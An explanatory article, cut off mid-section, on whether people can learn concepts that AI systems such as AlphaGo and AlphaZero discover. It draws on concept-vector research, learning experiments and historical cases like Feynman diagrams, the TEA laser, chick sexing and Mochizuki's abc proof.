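# Can people learn concepts that AI systems discover?

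## What does it mean to transfer a concept from a machine to a person?

AI systems trained on games, images, molecules or mathematics now outperform the best people at many tasks. Part of that advantage may come from ideas that no person has yet had. Transferring a concept from a machine to a person means extracting such an idea from the system and teaching it to someone, so that they become better at solving new problems on their own.

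The best-known case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. On 10 March 2016, in Seoul, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the second of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his time. At move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally against one of Lee's. Players call this a shoulder hit, and they rarely play it so far from the edge. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

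Any player who saw the game could copy the move, but it was harder to say what idea it belonged to. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, remarks in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that it went against all conventional teaching. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, a blog post from the day of the game, suggested that the shoulder hit made AlphaGo's earlier stones at moves 15 and 29 work together. That may well be right, but it explains only one position and does not tell a player when to try a similar move. Three days later the Korean professional Song Taegon, in Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a diary of the match, reported that people had begun to rethink moves they used to regard as bad. They did not yet have a rule for what to look for.

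### Representations, latent space and concept vectors

If AlphaGo had an idea behind move 37, the idea was in the form of numbers. A neural network, the kind of program at the core of AlphaGo, takes in a list of numbers and processes it in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the results, and passes a new list to the next layer. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. It takes in a chess position as 7,616 numbers, and the nineteenth layer of its network outputs 16,384. Those 16,384 numbers are the network's representation of the position at that layer, and no programmer decided what any of them should mean.

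Two numbers can mark a point on a map. In the same way, 16,384 numbers mark a point in a space of 16,384 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but the same geometry applies. A layer's latent space contains every pattern the layer can take, and each chess position corresponds to a point in it.

A concept vector is a direction in that space. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, use such vectors to look for chess ideas that people lack. Multiplying each number in a position's representation by the matching number in the vector, then adding the products, gives a score for how strongly the position shows the concept. In an invented layer with only three numbers and the concept vector (0, −1, 1), a position represented as (2, 0, 3) scores 0 + 0 + 3 = 3, and one represented as (2, 4, 1) scores 0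 − 4 + 1 = −3. The concept is strongly present in the first position, while the second position's representation points away from the concept vector.

The method assumes that networks store concepts along straight lines. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but defend it by noting that researchers have used linear methods to recover a wide range of concepts from many kinds of networks. The method would miss a concept that a network stores nonlinearly.

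Nearly all directions in a 16,384-dimensional space represent nothing of interest, so a direction must meet a further condition to count as a concept. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps with some task, and it is a unit because everything irrelevant has been removed. In their example, someone who has grasped what a beak is can pick out beaks on birds they have never seen. A concept can therefore be reused to solve new cases, and a concept vector is the form it takes inside a network.

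### What machines represent and what people know

Schut and colleagues draw the problem as two overlapping circles. One circle, M, holds what machines represent and the abilities that follow from it. The other, H, holds human concepts and knowledge. The overlap contains familiar chess concepts such as the worth of a queen or the value of space on the board. Some of H lies outside M. For example, a grandmaster can exploit an opponent's tiredness or shortage of time, but AlphaZero was trained only to find the best move, which doesn't require representing either. The part of M outside H, written M − H, contains machine-only concepts, which a machine represents and uses but people have not named or learned. Machine-to-human transfer means teaching people these concepts.

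The picture is useful, but the boundaries are less sharp than the circles suggest. H has to mean what the whole field knows, because a club player lacks thousands of ideas that every grandmaster has, and learning one of them from a chess program is ordinary study. Chess is convenient to work with because centuries of play and commentary give a fair estimate of what the field knows. Novelty also comes in degrees. Schut and colleagues count new connections between old concepts as part of M − H, and they admit that any description of a new chess idea in words will make it sound like an old one, since the words are old.

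A machine may beat people because it has knowledge they lack, because it reasons in new ways about knowledge they share, or because it examines far more positions. Schut and colleagues exclude the third case. If a program found a move by brute search alone, there may be no idea behind it for anyone to learn.

They give move 37 as their prominent example of M − H. It is a good example of an answer from outside human practice, but a weaker example of a concept that only machines have. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, but the same account gives the same odds for Lee Sedol's own move 78 in the fourth game, the one game he won. Since a person found that move, rarity alone does not show that a move is beyond human knowledge. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), an analysis with the later Go program KataGo, gives better evidence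 that move 37 was sound and not just lucky. KataGo would have made one other exchange of stones first and then played the same move. However, the two programs' agreement on a move does not establish that a reusable idea led them to it.

Transfer means that one person learns a concept previously found only in a machine, while adoption means that a community of players, doctors or mathematicians keeps using it. Either can happen without the other. A grandmaster may learn an idea that no one else ever plays, and a profession may copy a machine's moves for years without any member being able to apply the idea behind them to a new situation.

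### Answers, procedures, concepts and explanations

Copying a machine's move is easy to confuse with understanding the idea behind it, because both produce the same move in the position where the machine played it. A simpler task than Go helps to distinguish them. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) gave learners diagrams of electrical circuits in which exactly one component, a gate, was faulty, so a lightbulb stayed dark. Learners could supply power at a chosen test point and see whether the bulb lit, which narrowed down the fault's location. The goal was to choose a first test that would let them find the fault in as few tests as possible.

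Suppose any of eight gates in a circuit could be faulty. A machine could give a person an answer, such as "test at point C", which settles the first step for this circuit but doesn't help with the next one. It could also give a procedure: for each test point, count the gates that could still be faulty if the bulb came on and those that could still be faulty if it did not, then pick the point where the two counts are closest. A patient person can follow those steps on any circuit without knowing why they work.

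A learner who has the concept of halving the possibilities can find a blockage in a system of water pipes, or a number in an ordered list, without new instructions. Ai and colleagues tested their learners on both of these further tasks.

An explanation adds why halving is the right thing to do. If a test splits the suspects so that a share p of them falls on the smaller side, the information one can expect from it, in bits, is

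−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A test that splits the eight gates evenly (p = 1/2) yields 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single gate from the other seven (p = 1/8) yields about 0.54 bits. Repeated halving narrows eight suspect gates to one in three tests, whereas checking them one at a time may take seven.

Much of what AI has given to science so far is of the first kind. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) notes that deep networks often predict accurately without the explicit theories that scientists have traditionally favoured. Its leading example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. A public database now holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. A biologist who looks one up gets a valuable answer but does not become better at working out how other proteins fold.

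Explanation is the hardest of the four to define. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, point out that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason why a bank refused someone a loan, but it doesn't explain the refusal to that person. They argue that a reason counts as an explanation only if it bears on what the asker wants to know, lets the asker act in a more informed way, and is at least roughly true. So the same sentence can explain something to one person but not to another. "It reflects light of about 700 nanometres" explains the colour of a red car only to someone who knows what a wavelength is. A machine's account of its own concept faces the same difficulty, and for a concept in M − H the hearer may lack the terms that the account needs.

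Having a concept is also different from having an explanation of it. A chess player may recognise a certain kind of position and handle it well for a whole career without being able to say why the plan works. A listener may find an explanation satisfying and still do no better on the next problem. Besold and Uckelman ask that an explanation both satisfy its hearer and enable them to act, but a test score measures only the ability to act.

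### Michie's three grades and the explanatory effect

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, included that requirement in his 1988 ranking of learning systems. In Besold and Uckelman's summary, weak machine learning requires only that a system predict better as it receives more data. Strong machine learning also requires the system to express what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. Ultra-strong machine learning further requires the system to teach the user those rules, so that the user understands them and performs better than one who studied only the training data.

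AlphaGo easily meets the weak standard but fails the strong one, because what it learned is stored in its weights rather than in rules people can read. The circuit program that Ai and colleagues used meets the strong standard because it produces short logic programs that a specialist can follow line by line. Whether it meets the ultra-strong standard depends on whether people perform better after it teaches them, which researchers can't determine by inspecting the program.

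Besold and Uckelman's term "joint performance" leaves open whether the user still has the machine at hand. This matters for transfer because a novice who copies AlphaZero's moves could beat the world champion without learning anything. Ai and colleagues rule this out by taking the teaching material away before the test. They also relax Michie's demand for symbols, allowing the machine to teach in any format, including pictures. With these two changes, the ultra-strong standard can be measured as a difference in test scores.

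The experimenter draws two separate groups at random from the same population. One group studies a set of examples alone. The other studies what the machine has to offer about the same examples. Both then face new cases, without further sight of what they studied, and

explanatory effect = mean score of the machine-taught group − mean score of the self-taught group.

An effect above zero is necessary for ultra-strong learning. It is not sufficient, because a small difference can arise by luck.

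In an invented example, 80 chess players of similar strength take a test of 20 puzzles, and an experimenter randomly assigns them to two groups of 40. Both groups spend an hour on the same 30 solved puzzles, but only one group gets a machine's commentary. Then everyone takes a second test of 20 puzzles that none of them has seen.

| Group (invented figures) | First test | Second test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
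| Machine-taught | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Self-taught | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The machine-taught players improved by five puzzles, but the explanatory effect is only 13 − 12 = 1, because people gain the other four anyway from an hour with the examples. Even a gap of one puzzle could easily be chance. If individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of 4 puzzles, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(16/40 + 16/40), or about 0.9. If the self-taught group had reached 15, the effect would have been −2, meaning that the commentary did harm, even with the same machine-taught scores.

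An experimenter with only that row would see players go from 8 to 13 and credit the machine with all five extra puzzles. But practice or an easier second test could account for some of the rise. Players could also improve because a few surprising solutions teach them to distrust the natural move and look for a strange one, whatever the concept. A self-taught group that works through the same solved puzzles and sits the same second test gets all of these benefits too, so subtracting its gain removes them. In the best-known experiment in the field, Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters and compared their scores before and after, but had no self-taught group.

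When the machine teaches only by example, its lesson consists of puzzles and its solutions to them. If a control group studies the same puzzles and solutions, it receives the same lesson, so the measured effect of the teaching will be zero. The control group could instead study solved puzzles picked at random from the machine's games, which would isolate the benefit of grouping puzzles by concept. Using puzzles from human games would test whether the machine contributed anything.

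The choice of new cases matters just as much. Learners who train on circuits and are then tested on more circuits can score well by following a memorised procedure. If their advantage over the self-taught group disappears when the test switches to water pipes, they probably learned only the procedure.

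## How have people learned new scientific concepts from one another?

Scientists have often struggled to learn new ideas from other scientists, even though the teacher could talk, draw, answer questions and point out mistakes. Records of a few of these episodes are good enough to show what helped, how long the learning took and where it failed.

### Feynman diagrams

In the 1940s, some of the hardest calculations in physics were in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how electrons and light interact. Two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, the particles of light. They can exchange any number of photons, and a physicist has to add up the contributions from every possibility. Each extra photon brings in a factor of e² ≈ 1/137, where e is the electron's charge, so in principle the physicist can ignore exchanges of more than a few photons. But even the first round of corrections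 had hundreds of terms, and many calculations gave infinity.

Richard Feynman drew each possible interaction as a diagram. A straight line stands for an electron moving from one point to another, a wavy line for a photon, and a vertex, where the lines meet, for an electron emitting or absorbing a photon. Each electron line translates into one expression in a formula, each photon line into another, and each vertex into a factor of e. The simplest diagram of two electrons colliding has one photon and two vertices, so its formula has a factor of e². Two electrons can exchange two photons in nine ways, each with four vertices and a factor of e⁴. A physicist who has drawn all nine has a complete list of the integrals to work out.

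Physicists struggled with Feynman's diagrams at first, according to the historian Kaiser in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*. Feynman presented them in spring 1948 to a private meeting of 28 theorists in Pennsylvania. He spoke late in the day, after a very long lecture by Julian Schwinger, who had found a way to remove the infinities without drawings. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and Edward Teller kept interrupting, and others asked in exasperation what the rules were. Even Hans Bethe, a leading expert on the theory and Feynman's colleague at Cornell, needed repeated coaching. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdocs were still writing to each other to find out why they kept getting different answers to the same calculation.

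Freeman Dyson, a younger theorist, made Feynman's diagrams learnable. He had spent much of 1948 talking with Feynman and then several weeks with Schwinger. Dyson proved that Feynman's and Schwinger's methods were equivalent and wrote step-by-step rules for drawing the diagrams and turning them into formulas. His papers came out months before Feynman's own.

One might expect the diagrams to have spread through those papers, but mostly they didn't. In autumn 1948 Dyson joined 11 other young theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Their building was unfinished, so they spent much of the term in one office, where Dyson taught the others by organising calculations they could do together. Two of them, Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, worked out the electron's magnetic moment as 1.001147, in units where the uncorrected value is 1. The result agreed very well with the latest measurements.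 (Eight years later other physicists found algebraic errors in it, but these affected only the fifth decimal place.)

The postdocs then took jobs elsewhere and taught their own students. Between 1949 and 1954, 114 authors used the diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. By Kaiser's count, the Princeton postdocs and the people they trained submitted more than four-fifths of the articles. All but two of the authors had learned from this network or dealt directly with Feynman. Of the first-time users, 37% were graduate students and 45% were postdocs, according to Kaiser's lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare. The first textbook did not appear until 1955.

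Physicists outside the network did without the diagrams. One of Dyson's first converts advised a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change his dissertation topic or leave graduate school, because nobody there could teach him the method. Soviet physicists did not begin to use the diagrams at a comparable pace until the mid-1950s, when face-to-face workshops with Americans resumed.

Kaiser's figures cannot fully separate the effect of teaching from the effect of interest, because physicists in departments that hired none of the postdocs may also have been less interested in the problems the diagrams solved. But almost nobody learned the method from print alone, even though Dyson's published rules were available in libraries.

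The people who learned the diagrams also changed them. Fewer than 20% of the articles used them for the kind of calculation that Feynman and Dyson had in mind. More than half dealt with nuclear particles, where the number corresponding to 1/137 is between 7 and 57. Each further exchange then makes a term larger, so stopping after a few terms makes no sense. Feynman warned Enrico Fermi in 1951 not to believe such calculations. Physicists still used the diagrams to picture collisions or sort reactions. Students at Cornell, Columbia and Rochester developed visibly different styles. By the early 1960s, a group at Berkeley was trying to use the diagrams to replace the theory from which Dyson had derived them.

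This makes adoption harder to measure. A field could adopt a machine's concept but change it so much that a test based on the machine's version would no longer detect it.

### The TEA laser and tacit knowledge

Written instructions helped even less when physicists had to build a device. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure an electric current tends to jump through the gas as a spark instead of spreading evenly. The laboratory avoided this by sending the current across the tube in pulses too short for a spark to form. The parts were cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

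*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how the ability to build TEA lasers spread to British laboratories. In summer 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed their members, and later visited the five North American laboratories that had supplied them with information. Nobody he spoke to had built the laser using written sources alone, even counting unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Many needed more than one visit. In two cases scientists tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

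Collins explains this with the idea of tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that people use without stating it. He takes the idea from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In Collins's view, all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules, some of which may be impossible to state even in principle. For example, someone solving an equation knows that x means the same thing in chalk as in print, and the same thing on Tuesday as on Monday. A list of such rules would never end, and pupils do not learn algebra by memorising one.

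Collins's account of laboratories building a laser suggests that knowledge can go unshared even when it is easy to write down. One laboratory sent out equations for the curved shape of the electrodes, the metal parts that carry the current into the gas, and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found them impossible to make. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimates that the laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other. No one had written down that rough electrodes work, because the laboratory that sent the equations did not know it.

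Some scientists also withheld information on purpose. One said he told visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth", and others admitted that early articles served to claim priority and left out what a builder would need. Written accounts failed partly because of competition and partly because people did not know which details mattered, so their failure does not by itself show that the skill could not be put into words. A later article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool, but its American readers began by phoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were right.

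The delay can be much longer than it was with the laser. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, studied the measurement of sapphire's quality factor, which is higher when a vibrating crystal loses energy more slowly. Russian physicists had made the measurement about 20 years before anyone in the West managed to repeat it, in summer 1999. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached the West.

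### Chick sexing

Some skills that seem impossible to explain can be explained briefly. Egg producers want to remove male chicks within a day of hatching, before spending money on feed, but the sexes look almost identical at that age. Professional sexers press open the chick's vent and look at a bump about the size of a pinhead. They sort close to 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts say they often have no idea how they decide.

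The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to see the difference between male and female chicks in a published set of labelled pictures. Other psychologists had failed too. He and Margaret Shiffrar then visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that a bump there was usually rounded outwards in males and flat or hollowed in females. They sketched the two shapes for Carlson, and he agreed.

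*Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) tested whether a short written explanation was enough to teach novices to tell male chicks from female ones. Thirty-six students and faculty members with no experience judged 18 pictures, nine of each sex, without being told if they were right. Half then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and compared the male shape to a ball or watermelon and one of the female shapes to an upside-down pine tree. Everyone then judged the same pictures again in a new order. Five professionals with an average of 24 years in the job also took the test.

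| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | not retested |

The instructed novices also began making the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the two groups' scores rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 after it. This suggests that the sheet gave the novices much of what the professionals were using, at least for pictures.

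The two novice groups differed by 30 percentage points on the second test, a very large gap for a minute's reading. This does not quite meet Michie's standard for an explanatory effect, because the comparison group had no solved examples to study. The groups also came from two different universities, so the sheet was not assigned at random. But Biederman struggled for a long time with the labelled pictures, which suggests that self-study would not have closed much of the gap.

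A minute of reading did not replace years of training. The professionals scored so low because the pictures came from a set made to show rare and difficult types. They never misjudged the most common types, and when Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by how often each type occurs, the professionals' expected score rose to 84%, against 90% for the instructed novices. On live birds, which they can squeeze to make the bump clearer, the professionals reported top accuracies of about 99.4%. They recalled needing an average of 2.4 months to reach 95%. The years after that went into gaining the last few percentage points, and much of that time was spent learning rare types. The instruction sheet did not teach the rare types or how to handle a chick.

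None of the professionals remembered seeing a diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results. Their knowledge stayed tacit for decades, until two outsiders put it into words with the help of an expert, Carlson, who could point to what mattered, and a guess that they could test on beginners. Researchers who look for concepts inside a neural network are trying to do something similar, but they have no expert who can confirm their guesses as Carlson confirmed the sketch.

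### Inter-universal Teichmüller theory

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, released four long papers on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. He said they proved the abc conjecture, a famous problem about how addition and multiplication are related.

The conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a and b with no common factor, their sum c, and the product d of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so d = 210. But for 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is only 30, and c is about d to the power 1.43. The conjecture is that for any exponent above 1, only finitely many cases have c greater than d raised to that exponent.

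Three months later, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that a proof counts only once its author can convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job. Mochizuki has persuaded a few colleagues, and a journal of his own institute published the papers in 2021, but most number theorists still do not accept the proof.

The disagreement centres on one step in the third paper, from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German mathematicians, went to Kyoto to discuss it with Mochizuki and left convinced that the step did not work. Mochizuki compares their objection to a mistake about two positive numbers, A and B. Suppose that A = 2B by definition, and that someone proves −2B ≤ −2A + 1. Replacing 2B with A gives −A ≤ −2A + 1, and so the useful bound A ≤ 1. A reader who insists that A and B are the same number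 gets A = 2A, so A = 0, and concludes that the argument is nonsense. According to Mochizuki, his critics treat as identical objects that must be kept distinct for the theory to work. The critics see no reason in the papers why keeping them distinct should produce the bound.

Others take positions between the two sides. Joshi (2024), in *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller Spaces III*, calls the proof of Corollary 3.12 incomplete because it relies on many logically distinct versions of a structure whose existence the papers do not establish. He tries to supply what is missing. Mochizuki (2025), in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, still treats the objections as misunderstandings.

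In principle a computer could settle whether the proof is valid. Project LANA, an international group based at ZEN University in Japan, has been working full-scale since September 2024 to write IUT in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs in which software checks every step. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) reports that, as of July, many members still could not follow the step to Corollary 3.12 and the project was suspending judgment on the whole proof. They could not tell whether the papers contain a gap or whether they had not understood them deeply enough. The full interim report by Project LANA (2026) narrows the difficulty to whether two constructions at the end of the argument are compatible. To get that far, a reader must first learn the theory's concepts of Hodge theaters, prime strips, log-shells and the Theta-link.

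Mochizuki also has his own effort to formalize IUT in Lean. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents Lean as a way to communicate the theory as well as verify it, but in April the code for the disputed step was still a skeleton.

The conjecture may be settled without IUT. Lausson (2026) reports in *« C'est énorme pour la théorie des nombres »* that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 7 December 2026 that he had proved it with the AI model Claude. The 41 files he released did not include the proofs. A proof that does not use IUT would leave open whether Mochizuki's argument works, and would remove most number theorists' main reason for learning his theory.

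Fourteen years is a long time for specialists not to learn a theory from Mochizuki, who is alive and has spent years explaining it. The disputed step, Corollary 3.12, may be wrong, in which case there is nothing there to learn. If it is right, it is hard to learn partly because his results on the abc conjecture and related problems depend on it, so a reader who gets stuck there has little to show for months or years of work. By contrast, Karplus and Kroll had a number to compare with experiment soon after they began.

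### When a field's leaders stand in the way

A concept may also fail to spread because the people who could use it are committed to another approach. Kaiser found that older physicists did not retrain to use Feynman's diagrams. The physicist Max Planck held that a new scientific truth gains acceptance only when its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active in research when they died between 1975 and 2003. The study identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died. Comparing the changes in the two groups removes trends that affected both.

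After a star scientist died, papers in the subfield by the star's past collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6% (95% interval about 3% to 15%, calculated from the study's standard error). Total output rose by about 5%, too little to distinguish from no change. Most of the newcomers came from other fields rather than from rival groups within the subfield. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

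Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that star scientists generally used their control of grants or journals to block outsiders. The prospect of challenging a leading figure seems to have been enough to deter them. In some fields, though, the star's close collaborators could still limit entry after the star died.

These numbers measure who publishes in a field, not how easily any individual learned a concept. They also don't show that older scientists are generally closed to new ideas, a claim for which earlier studies found little support. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised differently, such as pure mathematics, so the results are weak evidence about IUT. The results do suggest that adoption of machine concepts could lag well behind transfer. Outsiders and students may take up an idea that established specialists have understood but decided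 to ignore.

### What a machine teacher can and cannot supply

The successful learners had problems to work on and a way to see early on that they were making progress. Dyson's postdocs had calculations to compare with experiment, and the laser builders could see whether their device worked. Most also had contact with someone who already had the skill. Chick sexing is a partial exception, since the novices never met a professional, but Biederman and Shiffrar had to meet one before they could write the novices' instruction sheet.

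Worked problems are the easiest of these for a machine to provide. AlphaZero can choose a move in as many chess positions as a learner wants to study, including positions that no person has ever played. A machine can also provide an early benefit when results come quickly. A chess player can try an idea against the program the same evening, whereas a biologist may need months in the laboratory to test a model's suggestion.

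When a computer has checked a formal mathematical proof, a reader who gets stuck on a line knows that the step is valid and that they only have to understand it. Readers of IUT have lacked this assurance, and Project LANA's members cannot yet know whether Corollary 3.12 is valid.

Personal contact with a teacher is harder to replace. A good teacher notices which mistake a pupil is making and can often tell what the pupil can safely ignore. AlphaZero only evaluates positions and picks moves, so it can show a player more moves but can't explain why a move is good. It also can't tell the player which details don't matter, just as the laser laboratory sent out exact equations without knowing that a banister rail would work. A language model can hold a conversation, but its explanation may not describe what produced its answer.

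One advantage of a program over the laser laboratories is that researchers can quickly run many experiments on it. They can move one pawn, run AlphaZero again and check whether it still chooses the same plan, then repeat this thousands of times. These experiments could show which details matter, even though the program cannot list them. The British laboratory that helped most of the others eventually tired of enquiries, which would not happen with a program, but rivalry could still lead the company that owns the program to keep secrets.

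Someone still has to run those experiments and learn to use the result. The two failed attempts to learn to build the laser from people who had never built one suggest that a description is often not enough. But only a few people have to learn directly from the machine. Once they can use the concept unaided, they can teach it to others, as Dyson did with diagrams he had not invented.

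## Do AI systems hold concepts that people lack?

An AI system may outperform people because it does more computation, uses familiar concepts in new ways, or has concepts that people lack. Only the last two involve an idea that people could try to learn.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, won by examining far more positions than any person could. Its programmers gave it chess knowledge that people already had.

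AlphaZero is harder to classify because its training builds the results of search into its network. Given a position, the network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search program uses those estimates to look ahead and usually finds better moves. Training then adjusts the network to suggest the better moves without a search. After a million rounds of this, the network can produce immediately much of what once required a search. It may do this using general ideas it has learned or a huge number of stored special cases.

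Some of AlphaZero's strength may also come from using old ideas in unusual positions. Schut and colleagues conjecture that people develop biases about which concepts matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero, which learned without human games, lacks them. If so, a grandmaster would learn when to use a familiar idea.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Researchers need to know which human concepts AlphaZero has before they can recognise a new one. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that chess players already use. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007.

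The researchers wrote each concept as a function that takes a chess position and returns a number. For example, one function returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 of these functions and took others from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that judges positions with a formula human programmers wrote. For each concept, they fitted a probe, a set of weights that scores one layer's outputs as a concept vector does. They chose the weights to match the concept's value on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested the probe on 30,000 new ones. If a calculation this simple recovers the value, the layer contains the information in an easily usable form.

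The probes covered every layer and many points in training. They generally couldn't recover the concepts well from the raw chess position or the untrained network, so AlphaZero must have learned to compute most of them. Many concepts became easy to recover after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Concepts typically became easier to recover with each layer through the first half of the network.

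AlphaZero also rediscovered the values of the pieces. McGrath and colleagues predicted its estimate of who was winning using only the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and the weights settled close to the values that beginners learn. AlphaZero learned about king safety later. Kramnik noticed the same order when he compared games between earlier and later versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen the other results.

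A probe can find information that the network hardly uses. For example, probes could recover Stockfish's measure of imbalance between the two sides' pieces from AlphaZero's early layers, but this measure had almost no influence on the network's final evaluation.

The second half of AlphaZero's network is mostly unexplained. Probes for many concepts stopped improving there or got worse, which suggests that those layers were choosing moves or computing something the probes didn't test for. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to recover from the network as AlphaZero improved, then harder as it improved further. McGrath and colleagues also split the network's activity into recurring patterns without naming any concepts in advance, but could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

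Those patterns are a good place to look for new concepts, but some could be familiar ideas that nobody tested for. One puzzling result in the study had a familiar explanation. The probe's estimate of Stockfish's overall score was badly wrong in some positions. In all 12 of the positions where it overrated White the most, White could take Black's queen during an exchange. AlphaZero's network seemed to be looking slightly ahead, which Stockfish leaves to its search. This made the network differ from the human formula in a way any chess player would understand.

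Some of what a network learns is an accident of training. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared the networks' preferences in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two networks gave a probability of about 90% to the Berlin defence as Black's reply, while the other two gave almost as much to a pawn move to a6. Many players today consider the two replies equally good. Someone who learned from only one of these networks could wrongly conclude that the reply it favours is better.

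### Do different networks learn the same things?

If separately trained networks arrive at the same representation, it is less likely to be an accident of one training run. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. They found that as vision models and language models grow, the distances they assign between items become more alike. They hypothesize that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

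Much of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. Larger networks use longer lists of numbers to represent each item, and longer lists look more similar by chance when researchers compare only a limited sample of items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which is more likely to be high by chance when the networks have many layers. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer corresponded between networks, repeated the whole comparison many times, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced.

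After this correction, the growing similarity in how networks arrange items overall largely disappeared, but networks still agreed on which items were close neighbours. If researchers list the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 pictures, two unrelated networks should share about 10/999, or 1%, of those neighbours by chance. Vision and language models share significantly more than that.

The agreement also extends beyond close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connected all the items in each network's latent space using the set of links with the smallest total length. Larger models had more of these links in common. When the links also had to have similar lengths in both networks, the agreement fell and the advantage of larger models faded. A group of examples that illustrates a concept in one network may therefore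 also belong together in another, even if the distances between them differ.

Similar representations across scientific models are evidence for a real concept only when the models also predict well. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some received a molecule as a string of text, others as the positions of its atoms in space. On materials similar to the training data, models that predicted energy more accurately also had representations closer to those of the best model. On large molecules unlike the training data, nearly all the models predicted poorly, yet their representations were very similar because they all lacked the same important information.

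*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the alignment between models may reflect spurious correlations. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence of convergence among networks that predict how an environment will change, but each network's design limited how far they converged. Even if every network shared a representation, it could be of something people already know.

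### Race in X-rays

Medicine provides the clearest evidence that networks can use information people had not noticed. Radiologists generally believed that they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary image networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random patient from a racial group than to a random patient outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On images from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, the networks' AUC was 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

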